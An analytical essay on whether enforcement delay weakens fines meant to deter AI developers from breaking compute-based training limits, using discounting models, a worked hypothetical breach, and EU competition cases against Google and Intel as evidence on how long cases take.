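# Enforcement delay and the deterrence of AI developers who might break training limits

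## Training limits, penalties and the question of timing

A training limit is a binding rule that bars a company from training an AI model with more than a set amount of computation, or from training one without permission. Several research groups have proposed such limits to slow or halt the development of the most capable AI systems. A limit works only if the penalty for breaking it outweighs the gain. For a large company, the penalty is usually a fine or another sanction at the end of a legal case. Legal cases about technology can last for years, while the company may finish its model within months. This delay may weaken the deterrent, but several legal tools could shorten the delay or compensate for it.

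### What a training run is and how its size is measured

The models behind today's chatbots and AI agents consist of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training run sets these numbers. Software feeds the model text or other data, compares its output with the right answer, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Later stages, called post-training, adjust the same parameters further so that the model follows instructions or works through problems in steps. All of this happens on specialised processors in data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use of AI compute as thousands of AI chips running for multiple months. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, work at roughly that scale.

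Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. (FLOP per second is a measure of speed.) There are two common ways to calculate the total. The first uses the size of the model and its training data. Each parameter takes part in about six operations for every token, or word fragment, in the data, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The second multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of their capacity that the run uses. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers bought from 2023 on, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 such chips perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days.

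The hardware method is useful for enforcement because an authority can use it without relying on the developer's word. Baker and colleagues describe power meters and similar sensors that would estimate how much computing a data centre has done, so that inspectors could check whether the declared runs account for all of it.

The amount of compute used to train a model is a rough proxy for how dangerous the model is. Each year, better algorithms and data let developers get more capability from the same amount of compute, so a fixed threshold permits increasingly capable models. Policymakers still favour compute thresholds because the chips are expensive and few companies make them.

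### Limits on paper, duties in force

The most detailed draft of a training limit is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would have a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban would constrain developers immediately, because some existing models already exceed the limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, and larger models existed at the time.

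Other drafts set different thresholds. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements and found that four name a threshold. One is the proposal by Scher and colleagues. The others, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The table compares the four with two laws that also use compute thresholds, the European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

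| Source of the rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What follows above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | approval and monitoring | proposal |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | ban on training | proposal |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | ban on training | proposal |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁵ | licence needed | proposal |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁷ | ban on training | proposal |
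| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | duties to notify, test, reduce risks and report incidents | law |
| California's act | 10²⁶ | duties to publish safety information and report incidents | law |

The same threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, triggers a ban in one row, a licence requirement in another and a set of duties in a third. Only the ban and the licence requirement are training limits. A developer that passes the threshold in Europe takes on extra duties, and the European Commission can fine it for neglecting them, but the Act does not cap the size of the training run.

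Two of the proposals also cap speed. Miotti and colleagues would limit each facility to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and Aguirre would set the limit at 10²⁰. At full speed, a facility would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP under the lower cap and about four months under the higher one. The cap therefore determines how long an authority has to notice a run before it finishes.

As of early December 2026 no government appears to have a training limit in force, but politics has moved closer to the idea during the autumn. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said that AI development needs to slow down, as Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, with a ban on narrow, plainly dangerous uses as the easiest and a general pause as the hardest. He placed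 a "speed limit" on AI systems that build improved versions of themselves just below the pause. Amodei now wants that speed limit written into law, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, and Anthropic already runs a version of it internally. A company's internal rule doesn't bind anyone else, and the company can drop it.

*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports a September bill in Congress that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. By December there were three more proposals, one of them still a discussion draft. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with the power to block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act is the strictest of the three on blocking models, but it would require approval only before release, after training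 is finished.

Washington and Beijing have not agreed on anything of the kind either. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that their September summit produced a channel for AI-related incidents and a date for further talks, but no major breakthrough. The understanding that followed in November concerned human control over military decisions, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist. Researchers who study the enforcement of training limits are therefore using evidence from existing rules to study rules that governments might adopt.

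### Becker's formula

An international agreement binds states. A company would feel it through national law, which would have to turn the limit into a prohibition with a penalty attached. Why a penalty should prevent anything is a question with a standard answer in economics, and it comes from Gary Becker's 1968 article *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach*. Becker treated offenders as people who compare what an offence brings in with what it is likely to cost them. Leaving aside attitudes to risk, the rule for a profit-seeking firm fits on one line. The firm complies if

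p × F > G

where F is the size of the sanction, p is the chance that an authority imposes it and the courts uphold it, and G is what the firm gains from the breach compared with obeying. The product p × F is the expected penalty. Take a fine of $100 million that has one chance in four of sticking. The expected penalty is $25 million, so the firm passes up a gain of $20 million and takes a gain of $30 million.

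In this calculation, doubling the fine deters as much as doubling the chance of paying it. Becker saw this as a case for large fines and limited enforcement, because inspectors and courts cost public money and raising a fine costs almost none. Most criminologists now disagree. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) write in *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for lawmakers, that certainty of punishment matters far more than severity, relying on a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin. They conclude that funding monitoring may deter more than raising statutory penalties. They add that a small fine can become a cost of doing business, and that a large one may deter only if there is a meaningful chance of detection.

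Both sides of that dispute leave out timing. The formula counts the $100 million penalty the same whether it falls due next month or in ten years, and it treats the gain the same way. Becker did allow for time within a sanction, by treating the cost of a prison term as a discounted sum of lost earnings, but he gave the wait before the sanction begins no symbol of its own. Curl and Rozenshtein tell lawmakers to ask whether anyone can observe compliance, who will enforce the rule and whether the consequences are enough to deter, but they don't tell them to ask when the consequences will arrive.

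### Beccaria's three properties

An older tradition did include timing. Cesare Beccaria, a Milanese jurist, published *On Crimes and Punishments* in 1764, and later writers drew from it three properties that make a punishment deter: certainty, severity and celerity (the speed with which punishment follows an offence). Certainty corresponds to Becker's p and severity to his F, but his formula has no term for celerity.

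Beccaria gave two reasons for punishing promptly. It spares the accused the torment of waiting, and it leads people to associate crime and penalty as cause and effect. The second reason is a claim about human psychology and may not apply to a company's board, which can read and understand a legal memo about a fine five years off. A board does have reason to care less about a late fine, because money due later is worth less today. Beccaria also came close to Becker's inequality. He argued that the harm of a punishment need only exceed the benefit of the crime, and that this harm should include the loss of whatever the crime had gained. For a company that has trained a forbidden model, that would mean losing the model.

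### From breach to payment

Six steps separate the start of a forbidden training run from the payment of a fine. Their names vary between legal systems, and some systems merge two of them.

1. Detection: an authority learns that a run has passed the limit, or that a developer started one without permission.
2. Investigation: officials gather logs, chip records and testimony, and work out how many operations the run used.
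3. Hearing: the developer sees the case against it and answers.
4. Decision: the authority or a court finds a breach and sets the sanction.
5. Appeal: higher courts review the finding, the amount or both, and the developer may not have to pay in the meantime.
6. Collection: the money changes hands, or an order takes final effect.

The enforcement lag is the time from the start of the breach until the sanction takes final effect. Each step lengthens the lag and is a point where the case can fail. Suppose a case has an 80% chance of getting through each step. Its chance of getting through all six is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Becker's p is the product of the probabilities at each step, so a legal system that adds a step to protect the accused may both lower p and lengthen the lag.

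Detecting a forbidden training run can take longer than the run itself. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the proposed checks by purpose, which also separates them by timing. On-site inspectors and monitoring devices on the chips could catch a forbidden run while it is under way, whereas audits of declared runs find false declarations afterwards. To find undeclared facilities, the authorities would depend on satellites, electricity records and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100 chips, and that detection gets much harder below that size. By the arithmetic above, a site of that size could pass the ceiling proposed by Scher and colleagues in three days. Koopmanschap and Barten's satellite estimate rests on a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may see more.

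Most research on training limits stops at detection, the first step. Koopmanschap and Barten say that they treat detection as the endpoint and do not specify what response would deter. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that the draft agreement also leaves the penalties for forbidden research open, and suggests that they could include prison. Scher guesses that a ban would cut work on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative and sensitive to the credibility of enforcement. That credibility depends on the five steps that follow detection.

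A developer can gain from a breach by using or selling the model as soon as training ends, which may be before an investigation has opened, while the sanction comes only at the end of those steps. Becker's formula can't be used to work out how this timing affects deterrence until G and F are each given a date.

The analysis assumes a calculating firm, one that breaks the limit when it expects to gain by doing so. Scher lists the expected cost of detection and sanction as only one of a range of reasons for obeying the law, and real executives may also fear disgrace or believe in the rule. Baker and colleagues point out, however, that competition tempts even well-meaning developers to neglect risks that fall on others. Fines are designed for the calculating firm, and the effect of delay should be clearest in its behaviour. Such a firm resembles one of three kinds of possible violator that Scher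 describes, an established, generally law-abiding company that the authorities already know. The other two, secret state programmes and ideologically driven researchers with few resources, may not care about a fine, however soon it comes.

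## How delay reduces the present value of a penalty

A late fine costs a company less than a prompt one because the company can earn a return on the money in the meantime. *Crime and (with a lag) punishment* (Listokin, 2007) gives the example of an offender who can borrow at 10% a year, for whom a $10 fine today is as severe as an $11 fine in a year. A $10 fine paid in a year is therefore a lighter penalty than a $10 fine paid today.

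Over several years the difference compounds. At a discount rate r, with returns added continuously, a dollar set aside now grows to e^(rT) dollars after T years, where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. To pay a fine of F in T years, a company needs to set aside only F × e^(−rT) today. That amount is the present value of the fine. Multiplied by the chance of having to pay, it gives the expected penalty as it looks on the day the company decides whether to break the limit:

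p × F × e^(−rT)

Here p is the chance of a fine and F is its size, as in Becker's formula. T is the enforcement lag in years, and r is the company's yearly discount rate as a decimal (0.15 for 15%). When T or r is zero, the expression reduces to Becker's p × F.

The gain needs the same treatment, so from here on G means the present value of the extra profits from the breach. The company complies if p × F × e^(−rT) is greater than G, which is the same as

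F > G × e^(rT) / p

To deter a violation, the fine must exceed the gain by a factor of e^(rT)/p. With p at 0.8 and r at 15%, that factor is 1.25 for an immediate fine, 2.6 after five years, 4.2 after eight and 8.8 after thirteen. Each extra year of delay reduces the penalty's present value by about 14%.

### The example breach

The remedies for delay can be compared by applying each to the same hypothetical case. A frontier developer starts a forbidden training run at month 0 and begins selling the model at month 6. From then until month 30, when rivals catch up, the developer makes $6 billion a year more profit than it would have by obeying. The fine is $20 billion, with a 0.8 chance of being imposed and upheld, and the developer's discount rate is 15%.

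Without discounting for delay, a developer that breaks the limit gains $12 billion and expects to lose 0.8 × $20 billion, or $16 billion. The expected loss exceeds the gain by $4 billion, so the developer obeys the limit.

With time included, each instant's profit has to be discounted from the date on which it arrives. Adding up the discounted profits between year 0.5 and year 2.5 gives, in billions of dollars:

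G = (6 / 0.15) × (e^(−0.15 × 0.5) − e^(−0.15 × 2.5))

= 40 × (0.928 − 0.687) = 9.6

Discounting reduces the developer's gain by only a fifth, because the profits come early. It can reduce the penalty by much more, as the table shows.

| Enforcement lag (years) | Discount factor e^(−0.15T) | Expected penalty today ($bn) | Fine needed to match the gain ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.741 | 11.9 | 16.2 |
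| 5 | 0.472 | 7.6 | 25.5 |
| 8 | 0.301 | 4.8 | 39.9 |
| 13 | 0.142 | 2.3 | 84.5 |

The breach becomes profitable when the delay T is long enough that 16 × e^(−0.15T) falls below 9.62. This happens at T = ln(16/9.62)/0.15, or about 3.4 years, and many large technology cases last longer than that.

A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. The profits arrive on average 1.5 years after the start, at the middle of the selling period. If we treat them as one payment of $12 billion on that date, the break-even lag is 1.5 + ln(16/12)/0.15, which is again 3.4 years. The relevant delay therefore runs from the middle of the earning period to the payment of the fine. If the $12 billion had arrived a year earlier, the authority would have had a year less to finish the case.

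### Which discount rate suits a developer

At least two rates could serve as a company's r. Its cost of capital is the average return that its lenders and shareholders require. Its hurdle rate is the minimum return that its managers require before they approve a project, and it is usually higher. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, measured both rates by having a team read 74,000 paragraphs from companies' conference calls with analysts between 2002 and 2021. The hurdle rates averaged 15.7%, and 90% of them were between 8% and 27.5%. The companies' own estimates of their cost of capital averaged 8.4%. The software company Intuit, for instance, told analysts in 2014 that its cost of capital was 9% or 9.5% and its hurdle rate was 15%.

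Part of that gap arises because many companies leave head-office costs out of their project forecasts and raise the hurdle rate to compensate. Where Gormsen and Huber could be sure that the forecasts included all such costs, the average hurdle rate was 11.5%. A fine has no head-office costs, so 11.5% is the better guide to how a typical company in their sample would discount a fine.

A frontier developer may well have a higher hurdle rate than the average firm. Gormsen and Huber (2025) report in *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, a later summary of their research, that hurdle rates exceed the cost of capital by more at companies with little competition, tight finances or unusual risks of their own. Other evidence suggests a lower rate. *Calibrate Your Hurdle Rate with the Latest Research on Cost of Capital* (2026), a survey report from AFP, an association of finance professionals, reports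 that most organisations use their cost of capital as the baseline hurdle rate, while others add a buffer for risk.

The example's result depends substantially on r. The next table applies each rate to both the gain and the fine.

| Discount rate | What it corresponds to | Gain today ($bn) | Lag after which the breach pays (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.75% | average cost of debt | 11.2 | 7.5 |
| 8.4% | average cost of capital | 10.6 | 4.9 |
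| 11.5% | average hurdle, all overhead counted | 10.1 | 4.0 |
| 15% | the example breach | 9.6 | 3.4 |
| 27.5% | top of the usual range of hurdles | 8.0 | 2.5 |

(Companies quote yearly rates, while the formula compounds continuously. A quoted 15% is about 14% in the formula, which moves the break-even lag from 3.4 to 3.5 years.)

There is a reasonable case for the low end of the table. Textbook finance matches the discount rate to the risk of the payment. A hurdle rate applies to projects that might fail, but a fixed fine doesn't shrink when business is bad. Until the developer pays, the delay works like a loan from the state, and a company with good credit saves only what it would have paid a bank for the same loan. If the developer discounts its uncertain profits at 15% but the fine at 4.75%, the breach becomes profitable only if the fine is delayed by more than 10.7 years. A developer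 short of cash can't borrow freely at 4.75%, and a late fine leaves it with money for projects that it expects to return 15% or more. The 3.4-year figure therefore applies to this kind of developer.

Two further risks reduce the expected penalty: the developer may fail before it pays, or a new government may repeal the rule and drop the case. If the yearly chance of such an event is h, the expected penalty shrinks to p × F × e^(−(r+h)T), as if the discount rate had risen by h. With h at 5%, the breach becomes profitable once the delay exceeds 2.5 years instead of 3.4, assuming that these risks don't affect the early profits. The probability p must cover only the legal risk, or the calculation will count these two risks twice.

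Managers who decide to break a limit may also leave before the company is fined. A manager who expects to stay about five years, and who cares about neither profits nor fines after that, adds roughly 20 percentage points to the company's discount rate. At the resulting rate of 35%, the breach is profitable if the fine comes more than 2.3 years later. Paying managers in shares counteracts this. If investors expect a fine, the share price falls long before the company pays it, so the manager bears part of the loss, discounted at a rate closer to the investors' than to their own.

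An authority might not have to guess a developer's discount rate, r, because managers sometimes state their company's rate in public. They have reason to be accurate, since plaintiffs use conference calls as evidence in securities lawsuits. Gormsen and Huber found that most companies change their rate less than once in five years, so a published rate is likely to hold for much of a case.

### What theory adds to the formula

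The formula treats the lag as fixed. Davis (1988), in *Time and Punishment*, let it depend on the offender, who is caught sooner the more often he offends. Davis concluded that, whatever the offender's attitude to risk, a higher chance of detection is more likely to deter than a comparable increase in the penalty. A stripped-down model shows why. Suppose an offence earns y a year until detection, which has a yearly chance λ, ends the income and brings a fine F. The present value of offending is then

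(y − λF) / (r + λ)

Raising the penalty F by 1% reduces only the numerator. Raising the detection rate λ by 1% reduces the numerator by the same amount and also increases the denominator, because the income stops sooner. Raising λ therefore deters more than raising F by the same percentage whenever the offence is worth committing. This advantage depends on detection ending the income. In the example breach, the developer keeps selling the model during the legal dispute, so raising the detection probability p by 10% deters exactly as much as raising F by 10%.

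Economists have found other ways in which discounting favours certainty over severity, but they concern prison. Polinsky and Shavell (1999), in *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence*, compared making prison terms longer with making them more likely. The extra years of a longer term come at its end, so an offender who discounts the future gives them the least weight. A fine is a single payment, so doubling it doubles its present value, however long the delay. Mungan and Klick (2015), in *Discounting and Criminals' Implied Risk Preferences*, considered a thief who buries the loot and can enjoy it only after leaving prison. Each extra year in prison reduces the loot's present value by less than the year before, so the thief responds more to certainty than to severity. This reasoning does not apply to a developer that can use its model throughout the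 case. Certainty may still matter more than severity for companies, as most criminologists hold for crime in general, but discounting alone is no reason to expect this when the sanction is a fine.

Some people discount less consistently than the formula assumes, giving extra weight to the present and treating all later dates as much the same. Economists call this present bias. *Celerity of punishment and deterrence* (Friehe and Miceli, 2023) applies both ordinary discounting and present bias to the speed of punishment. *Inmate Assistance Programs* (Friehe and Mungan, 2024) uses a simple version of present bias, in which a person multiplies every future payoff by a number β below one and applies no other discount. If the gain is immediate and the penalty comes later, the offence is tempting when the gain exceeds β × p × F. With β at 0.7, the penalty loses 30% of its weight whether it comes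 next month or in ten years. On this model, shortening a case from eight years to three would not strengthen deterrence, because only a penalty imposed at the moment of the offence avoids the discount.

*Present Bias and Criminal Law*, an article in the University of Illinois Law Review, recommends that the state make the costs of crime immediate or defer its benefits. The benefits of breaking a training limit are already deferred. When the developer decides to start the run, both the profits and the fine lie in the future, so the present-bias factor β applies to both and cancels out. Present bias would have more influence on a decision with an instant reward, such as releasing a finished model.

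Hyperbolic discounting is a related approach in which value falls steeply at first and slowly later. A common form divides the penalty by 1 + kT, where k measures impatience and T is the delay in years. With k at 0.15, a fine thirteen years away keeps 34% of its value, against 14% under the ordinary formula. *The Optimal Deterrence of Crime* (2019) applies hyperbolic discounting to drunk drivers and finds that a delayed sentence must be longer to have the same effect. A large company's finance department is more likely to use the ordinary formula, so this section uses it for the example breach.

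Experiments on timing have mostly involved short delays, for which discounting predicts little effect. At a discount rate of 15% a year, a three-month delay reduces the present value of a fine by less than 4%. *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* (Dušek and Traxler, 2024) compared late speeding tickets with prompt ones and found no robust difference in how much drivers slowed down afterwards.

### Interest, deposits and daily penalties

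Listokin proposes to cancel the effect of delay by raising the nominal penalty as the delay grows, much as courts add interest to damages for the time before judgment. Punishment need not become harsher on average, because offenders punished quickly would receive less than they do now. Listokin also cites the American judge Richard Posner's observation that delay hurts defendants who wait in jail and helps those who are free on bail. A company under investigation is like a defendant free on bail, unless something restricts it in the meantime.

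If interest at a rate i runs from the start of the breach, the present value of the expected penalty is p × F × e^((i−r)T). Delay does not change this value if i equals r, but if i is lower than r, delay still reduces it, though more slowly than it would without interest. The starting date is as important as the rate, because interest that runs only from the decision does not offset the delay during the years of investigation.

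A company that appeals may instead have to pay at once and get a refund if it wins, or provide a bank guarantee. Suppose the decision on the example breach comes in year 3 and the appeal ends in year 5. To deter the breach, the penalty must still outweigh a gain of $9.6 billion.

| Rule for a five-year case | Expected penalty today ($bn) | Does the breach pay? |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 7.6 | yes |
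| Bank guarantee during the appeal, at a fee of 1% a year | 7.8 | yes |
| Interest of 5% during the appeal | 8.4 | yes |
| Interest of 5% from the start of the breach | 9.7 | barely not |
| Payment at the decision, refundable with 15% interest | 10.2 | no |
| Interest of 15% from the start of the breach | 16.0 | no |

Requiring payment at the decision, before any appeal, cuts the developer's wait from five years to three. It also gives the developer less reason to appeal just to delay payment. But if the refund carries less than 15% interest, a developer that wins its appeal still bears a cost, which is hard on a company that did nothing wrong.

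A bank guarantee protects the authority against the developer's insolvency during the appeal, because the bank will pay if the developer can't. But the delay remains almost as valuable to the developer as before, because the developer keeps its cash and pays the bank only a small fee. A guarantee has nearly the same effect as immediate payment only if the bank demands the full sum in cash as security.

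Daily penalties add up for as long as the breach continues, so their effect depends on when the breach legally ends. Suppose a penalty of $10 million a day is added to the $20 billion fine, due on the same date and with the same 0.8 chance. If it runs only during the six months of training, it adds $1.8 billion and raises the break-even lag from 3.4 years to 4.0. If selling the model also counts as a breach, the penalty runs to month 30, adds $9.1 billion and raises the break-even lag to 5.9 years. If it runs until the developer deletes the model, and the developer keeps the model until the case ends, the break-even lag is about 10.5 years.

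Even if a penalty accrues daily without limit, a long enough delay reduces its present value. The accrued sum grows linearly while the discount grows exponentially, so the present value of the daily penalties peaks at a lag of 1/r and then falls. At a discount rate of 15%, the peak comes at 6.7 years.

### Fines tied to turnover

Some laws set fines as a share of the company's turnover in the year before the decision. The fine then grows with the company during the case. If turnover grows at a yearly rate g and the developer pays as soon as the authority decides, the expected penalty is

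p × F × e^((g−r)T)

where F is now the fine calculated on turnover in the year before the breach. For a company that grows more slowly than its discount rate, delay still pays. If g equals r, delay makes no difference, and if g is higher, each year of delay makes the penalty heavier. The table uses the example breach, with a share of turnover that comes to $20 billion at the outset.

| Yearly growth of turnover | Expected penalty today after 5 years ($bn) | After 8 years ($bn) | After 13 years ($bn) |
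|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.6 | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 12.5 | 10.7 | 8.4 |
| 15% | 16.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 30% | 33.9 | 53.1 | 112.5 |

At 10% growth, the breach is profitable only if the penalty is delayed by more than about ten years, so this form of indexing helps a lot even where it doesn't fully offset the effect of the delay. It also doesn't require an estimate of r, and it captures some of the proceeds when the forbidden model drives the growth.

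The 30% growth rate in the bottom row can't last. Over thirteen years, it would multiply turnover by almost fifty and bring the fine to nearly $1 trillion. Growth that fast is plausible for a few years of a case, and during those years the developer has a reason to settle early. The authority has a reason to delay, since it could collect more by waiting while the model stays on the market.

Appeals weaken the effect because turnover growth after the decision doesn't raise the fine, while discounting continues until the developer pays. If the decision comes in year 3 and payment in year 5, turnover has to grow by 25% a year to offset the whole delay, though growth of about 8% a year is enough to keep the example breach unprofitable. The protection disappears if turnover falls, or if the developer can move its sales to a company that the fine doesn't reach. If turnover shrinks by 10% a year,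 a fine decided and paid after five years is worth $4.6 billion on the day of the breach.

### Why a larger fine can't always make up for delay

In theory, a large enough fine offsets any delay. In the example, a thirteen-year case requires a fine of $84.5 billion, about seven times the undiscounted profit. But laws usually cap fines at a fixed sum or a share of turnover, and a court may find a fine of that size out of proportion to the offence. That possibility lowers p, which raises the necessary fine again.

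A company also can't lose more than it has. If the developer could raise at most $40 billion when the fine is due, raising the fine above that sum adds nothing to deterrence, and no fine deters the example breach once the lag passes eight years. The problem is worst for a developer that stakes its survival on the forbidden model, because the developer can afford the fine if the model succeeds, and the fine falls on a bankrupt company and its creditors if the model fails.

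Larger fines also increase the reward for delay. For a developer with a 15% discount rate, putting off a $20 billion fine for a year after it falls due is worth up to $2.8 billion, far more than a year of litigation is likely to cost. For an $84.5 billion fine, the same delay is worth $11.8 billion. A legislature that raises fines to make up for slow cases therefore gives developers more reason to prolong those cases, unless interest or immediate payment removes the reward.

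## How long technology cases take, stage by stage

The example breach is profitable if the fine arrives more than 3.4 years after the forbidden run begins. Since no training limit appears to be in force, the closest evidence on how long a case would last comes from competition law. Authorities have used it against large technology companies for decades, and the companies have challenged them in court. Most of these cases concern abuse of dominance, in which a company uses its dominant position in a market to shut out rivals. In the European Union, the European Commission investigates and sets the fine. The company can challenge the decision before the General Court and then appeal, on points of law only, to the Court of Justice.

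### Google Android

From 2011, Google required phone makers that wanted its app store on their Android phones to install its search app too, and from 2012 its Chrome browser. FairSearch, an association of technology companies, complained to the Commission in March 2013. The case ended on 2 July 2026, when the Court of Justice of the European Union issued its *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026), which gives the date of each step.

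| Stage | From | To | Months (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct before the first complaint | January 2011 | March 2013 | 27 |
| Complaint and first inquiries | March 2013 | April 2015 | 25 |
| Formal investigation | April 2015 | July 2018 | 39 |
| Challenge in the General Court | July 2018 | September 2022 | 50 |
| Appeal to the Court of Justice | September 2022 | July 2026 | 46 |

The case took 13 years and 3 months from complaint to final judgment, including 8 years in the two courts. The enforcement lag, measured from the start of the conduct, was 15.5 years.

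The Commission had to prove many points in its case against Google. It sent requests for information to Google, its customers and its competitors, and defined four kinds of market, from app stores for Android phones to internet search in each European country. For each pair of products that Google tied together, the legal test had five parts: the products had to be separate, Google had to dominate the market for the first, customers had to be unable to get the first without the second, the tying had to shut out competition, and Google had to have no objective justification for it.

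Much of the dispute was about whether the ties shut out competition. The General Court held that the Commission had to look closely at the ties' actual effects, which brought in evidence on how far users stick with preinstalled apps. Google argued that the Commission should also have assessed what competition would have been like without the ties, and shown that the ties could exclude a rival as efficient as Google. The Court of Justice rejected both arguments, as Van Gerven, Leslie and colleagues explain in *Google Android*, but by then thirteen years had passed since the complaint.

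The General Court annulled one of the Commission's four findings, which concerned Google's payments to phone makers and network operators. Google had given them a share of its advertising revenue if they installed no rival search service on an agreed range of devices. The court found that the Commission had not properly assessed how much of the market the payments covered and had made mistakes in testing their effect on an efficient rival. It also reduced the fine by 5%, from €4.343 billion to €4.125 billion, and the Court of Justice left that sum in place.

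Access to the file takes time in any large case. A company facing charges has a right to see the evidence, but the European Commission first has to protect other companies' business secrets. The Commission's *EU antitrust procedural rules (revision)* (2025), a call for evidence on reform, describes this process as inefficient and says that confidentiality disputes use up a lot of resources. The procedures date from the era of paper documents, and digital records have made the files much larger. Formal complaints also add work, because the complainant is entitled to a decision even when the Commission wants to drop the matter.

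The courts also add delay. The General Court let eleven outside parties join Google's case, five on Google's side and six on the Commission's, but only ordered this almost a year after Google's application. At the Court of Justice, the parties waited 26 months for a hearing. The Advocate General, who advises the judges, gave an opinion five months later, and the judges took another year to rule.

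### The order to stop and the final fine

The Commission's decision of July 2018 gave Google 90 days to end the practices. An appeal does not in principle suspend a decision's effect, as *Google Android* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, notes for the final stage. Google therefore had to change its contracts by around October 2018, more than seven and a half years before the fine became final in 2026. It had ended the last of the disputed revenue-sharing deals in March 2014, before the formal investigation opened.

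The fine stayed unpaid for much longer. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in its annual reports that it had given the Commission bank guarantees instead of cash. The company therefore kept most of the benefit of the delay.

The size of the fine depended on how long the conduct had lasted. The Commission took 11% of Google's relevant European sales in 2017, multiplied it by the 7.52 years of the conduct, and added another 11% of those sales as a deterrent. The fine implies relevant sales of about €4.6 billion. A longer breach leads to a larger fine, but the formula counts only the years of the conduct, not the eight years in court that followed.

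At Android's pace, an order to stop would come too late to help in the example breach. Even if a rival complained on the day the run began, the order would take effect around month 67, three years after the developer's extra profits had ended. Late orders have often worked poorly in competition cases too. Wolters Kluwer's *How Effective Have EU Antitrust Remedies Been under Regulation 1/2003?*, a blog post by some of the researchers who reviewed these remedies for the Commission, reports that in twelve important cases companies fully carried out three quarters of the remedies, but fewer than half of the remedies fully achieved their aim. Poor design was one reason and delay was another, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Fixing the fix?*, a separate account of the same study. In one case, the Commission capped a patent holder's royalties only after the market had adjusted to the higher rates.

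### Intel

The Intel case is older than the Android case and may still not be over. The Commission began investigating in 2004, after complaints from the rival chip maker AMD, and fined Intel €1.06 billion in May 2009 for conduct between October 2002 and December 2007, according to LexBlog. It objected to Intel's loyalty rebates to computer makers and its payments to HP, Acer and Lenovo to delay, limit or cancel products with AMD chips.

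*Microprocessors market* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, lists the five court judgments that followed. The General Court upheld the whole decision in 2014. In 2017 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside and sent the case back. In 2022 the General Court annulled most of the decision because the Commission had not proved enough of its case, and in 2024 the Court of Justice rejected the Commission's appeal. In September 2023, the Commission had adopted a new decision on the payments alone, with a fine of €376 million. The General Court upheld that decision in December 2025 but reduced the fine to €237 million, 22% of the fine the Commission first imposed.

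*Intel saga may finally be at an end*, a note on that ruling by the law firm Macfarlanes, puts the length of the proceedings at more than 25 years. The case is still not over, because Intel has appealed again, as MLex reports in *Intel's EU court appeal against reduced €237m fine is published*.

The judges reduced Intel's fine because the payments had affected relatively few computers and because there was a twelve-month gap between some of the payments. The delay alone did not justify a reduction, and Hanke (2026) writes in *A Story of Lengthy Proceedings and Unexplored Shortcuts* that excessive delay does not do so automatically. Automatic reductions would weaken penalties further, since delay already lowers the present value of a fine, and would give companies another reason to prolong their cases.

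Because the courts had already confirmed the unlawful payments, the Commission could recalculate the fine without proving them again or issuing new charges. The new decision still came 20 months after the 2022 judgment.

Unlike Google, Intel paid its original fine in 2009, and the Commission had to return the money after the 2022 judgment. An authority that collects a fine when it issues its decision may therefore have to repay it thirteen years later.

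### What the averages count

Published averages for EU cases range from about two years to more than five. The most detailed come from the Commission-funded *Support Study for the Evaluation of Regulations 1/2003 and 773/2004* (Steppe, Devroe and colleagues, 2024). For 190 Commission decisions, the study measured the time from the formal complaint or the first investigative step, whichever came first, to the decision.

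The remedies study, which covers 108 non-cartel decisions, gives much shorter times. Wolters Kluwer reports an average of 45 months for prohibition decisions, in which the Commission finds a breach. Commitment decisions, in which a company promises to change its conduct and the Commission makes the promise binding without finding a breach, take an average of 26 months.

Others put the average investigation at five years. Csiszár (2025), a former director in the Commission's competition department, says in the talk *Google 15 Years On* that the Commission has acknowledged this figure. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2025) cites a similar figure for cartels from Wouter Wils, who found that cases ending between 2008 and 2023 took an average of 1,841 days.

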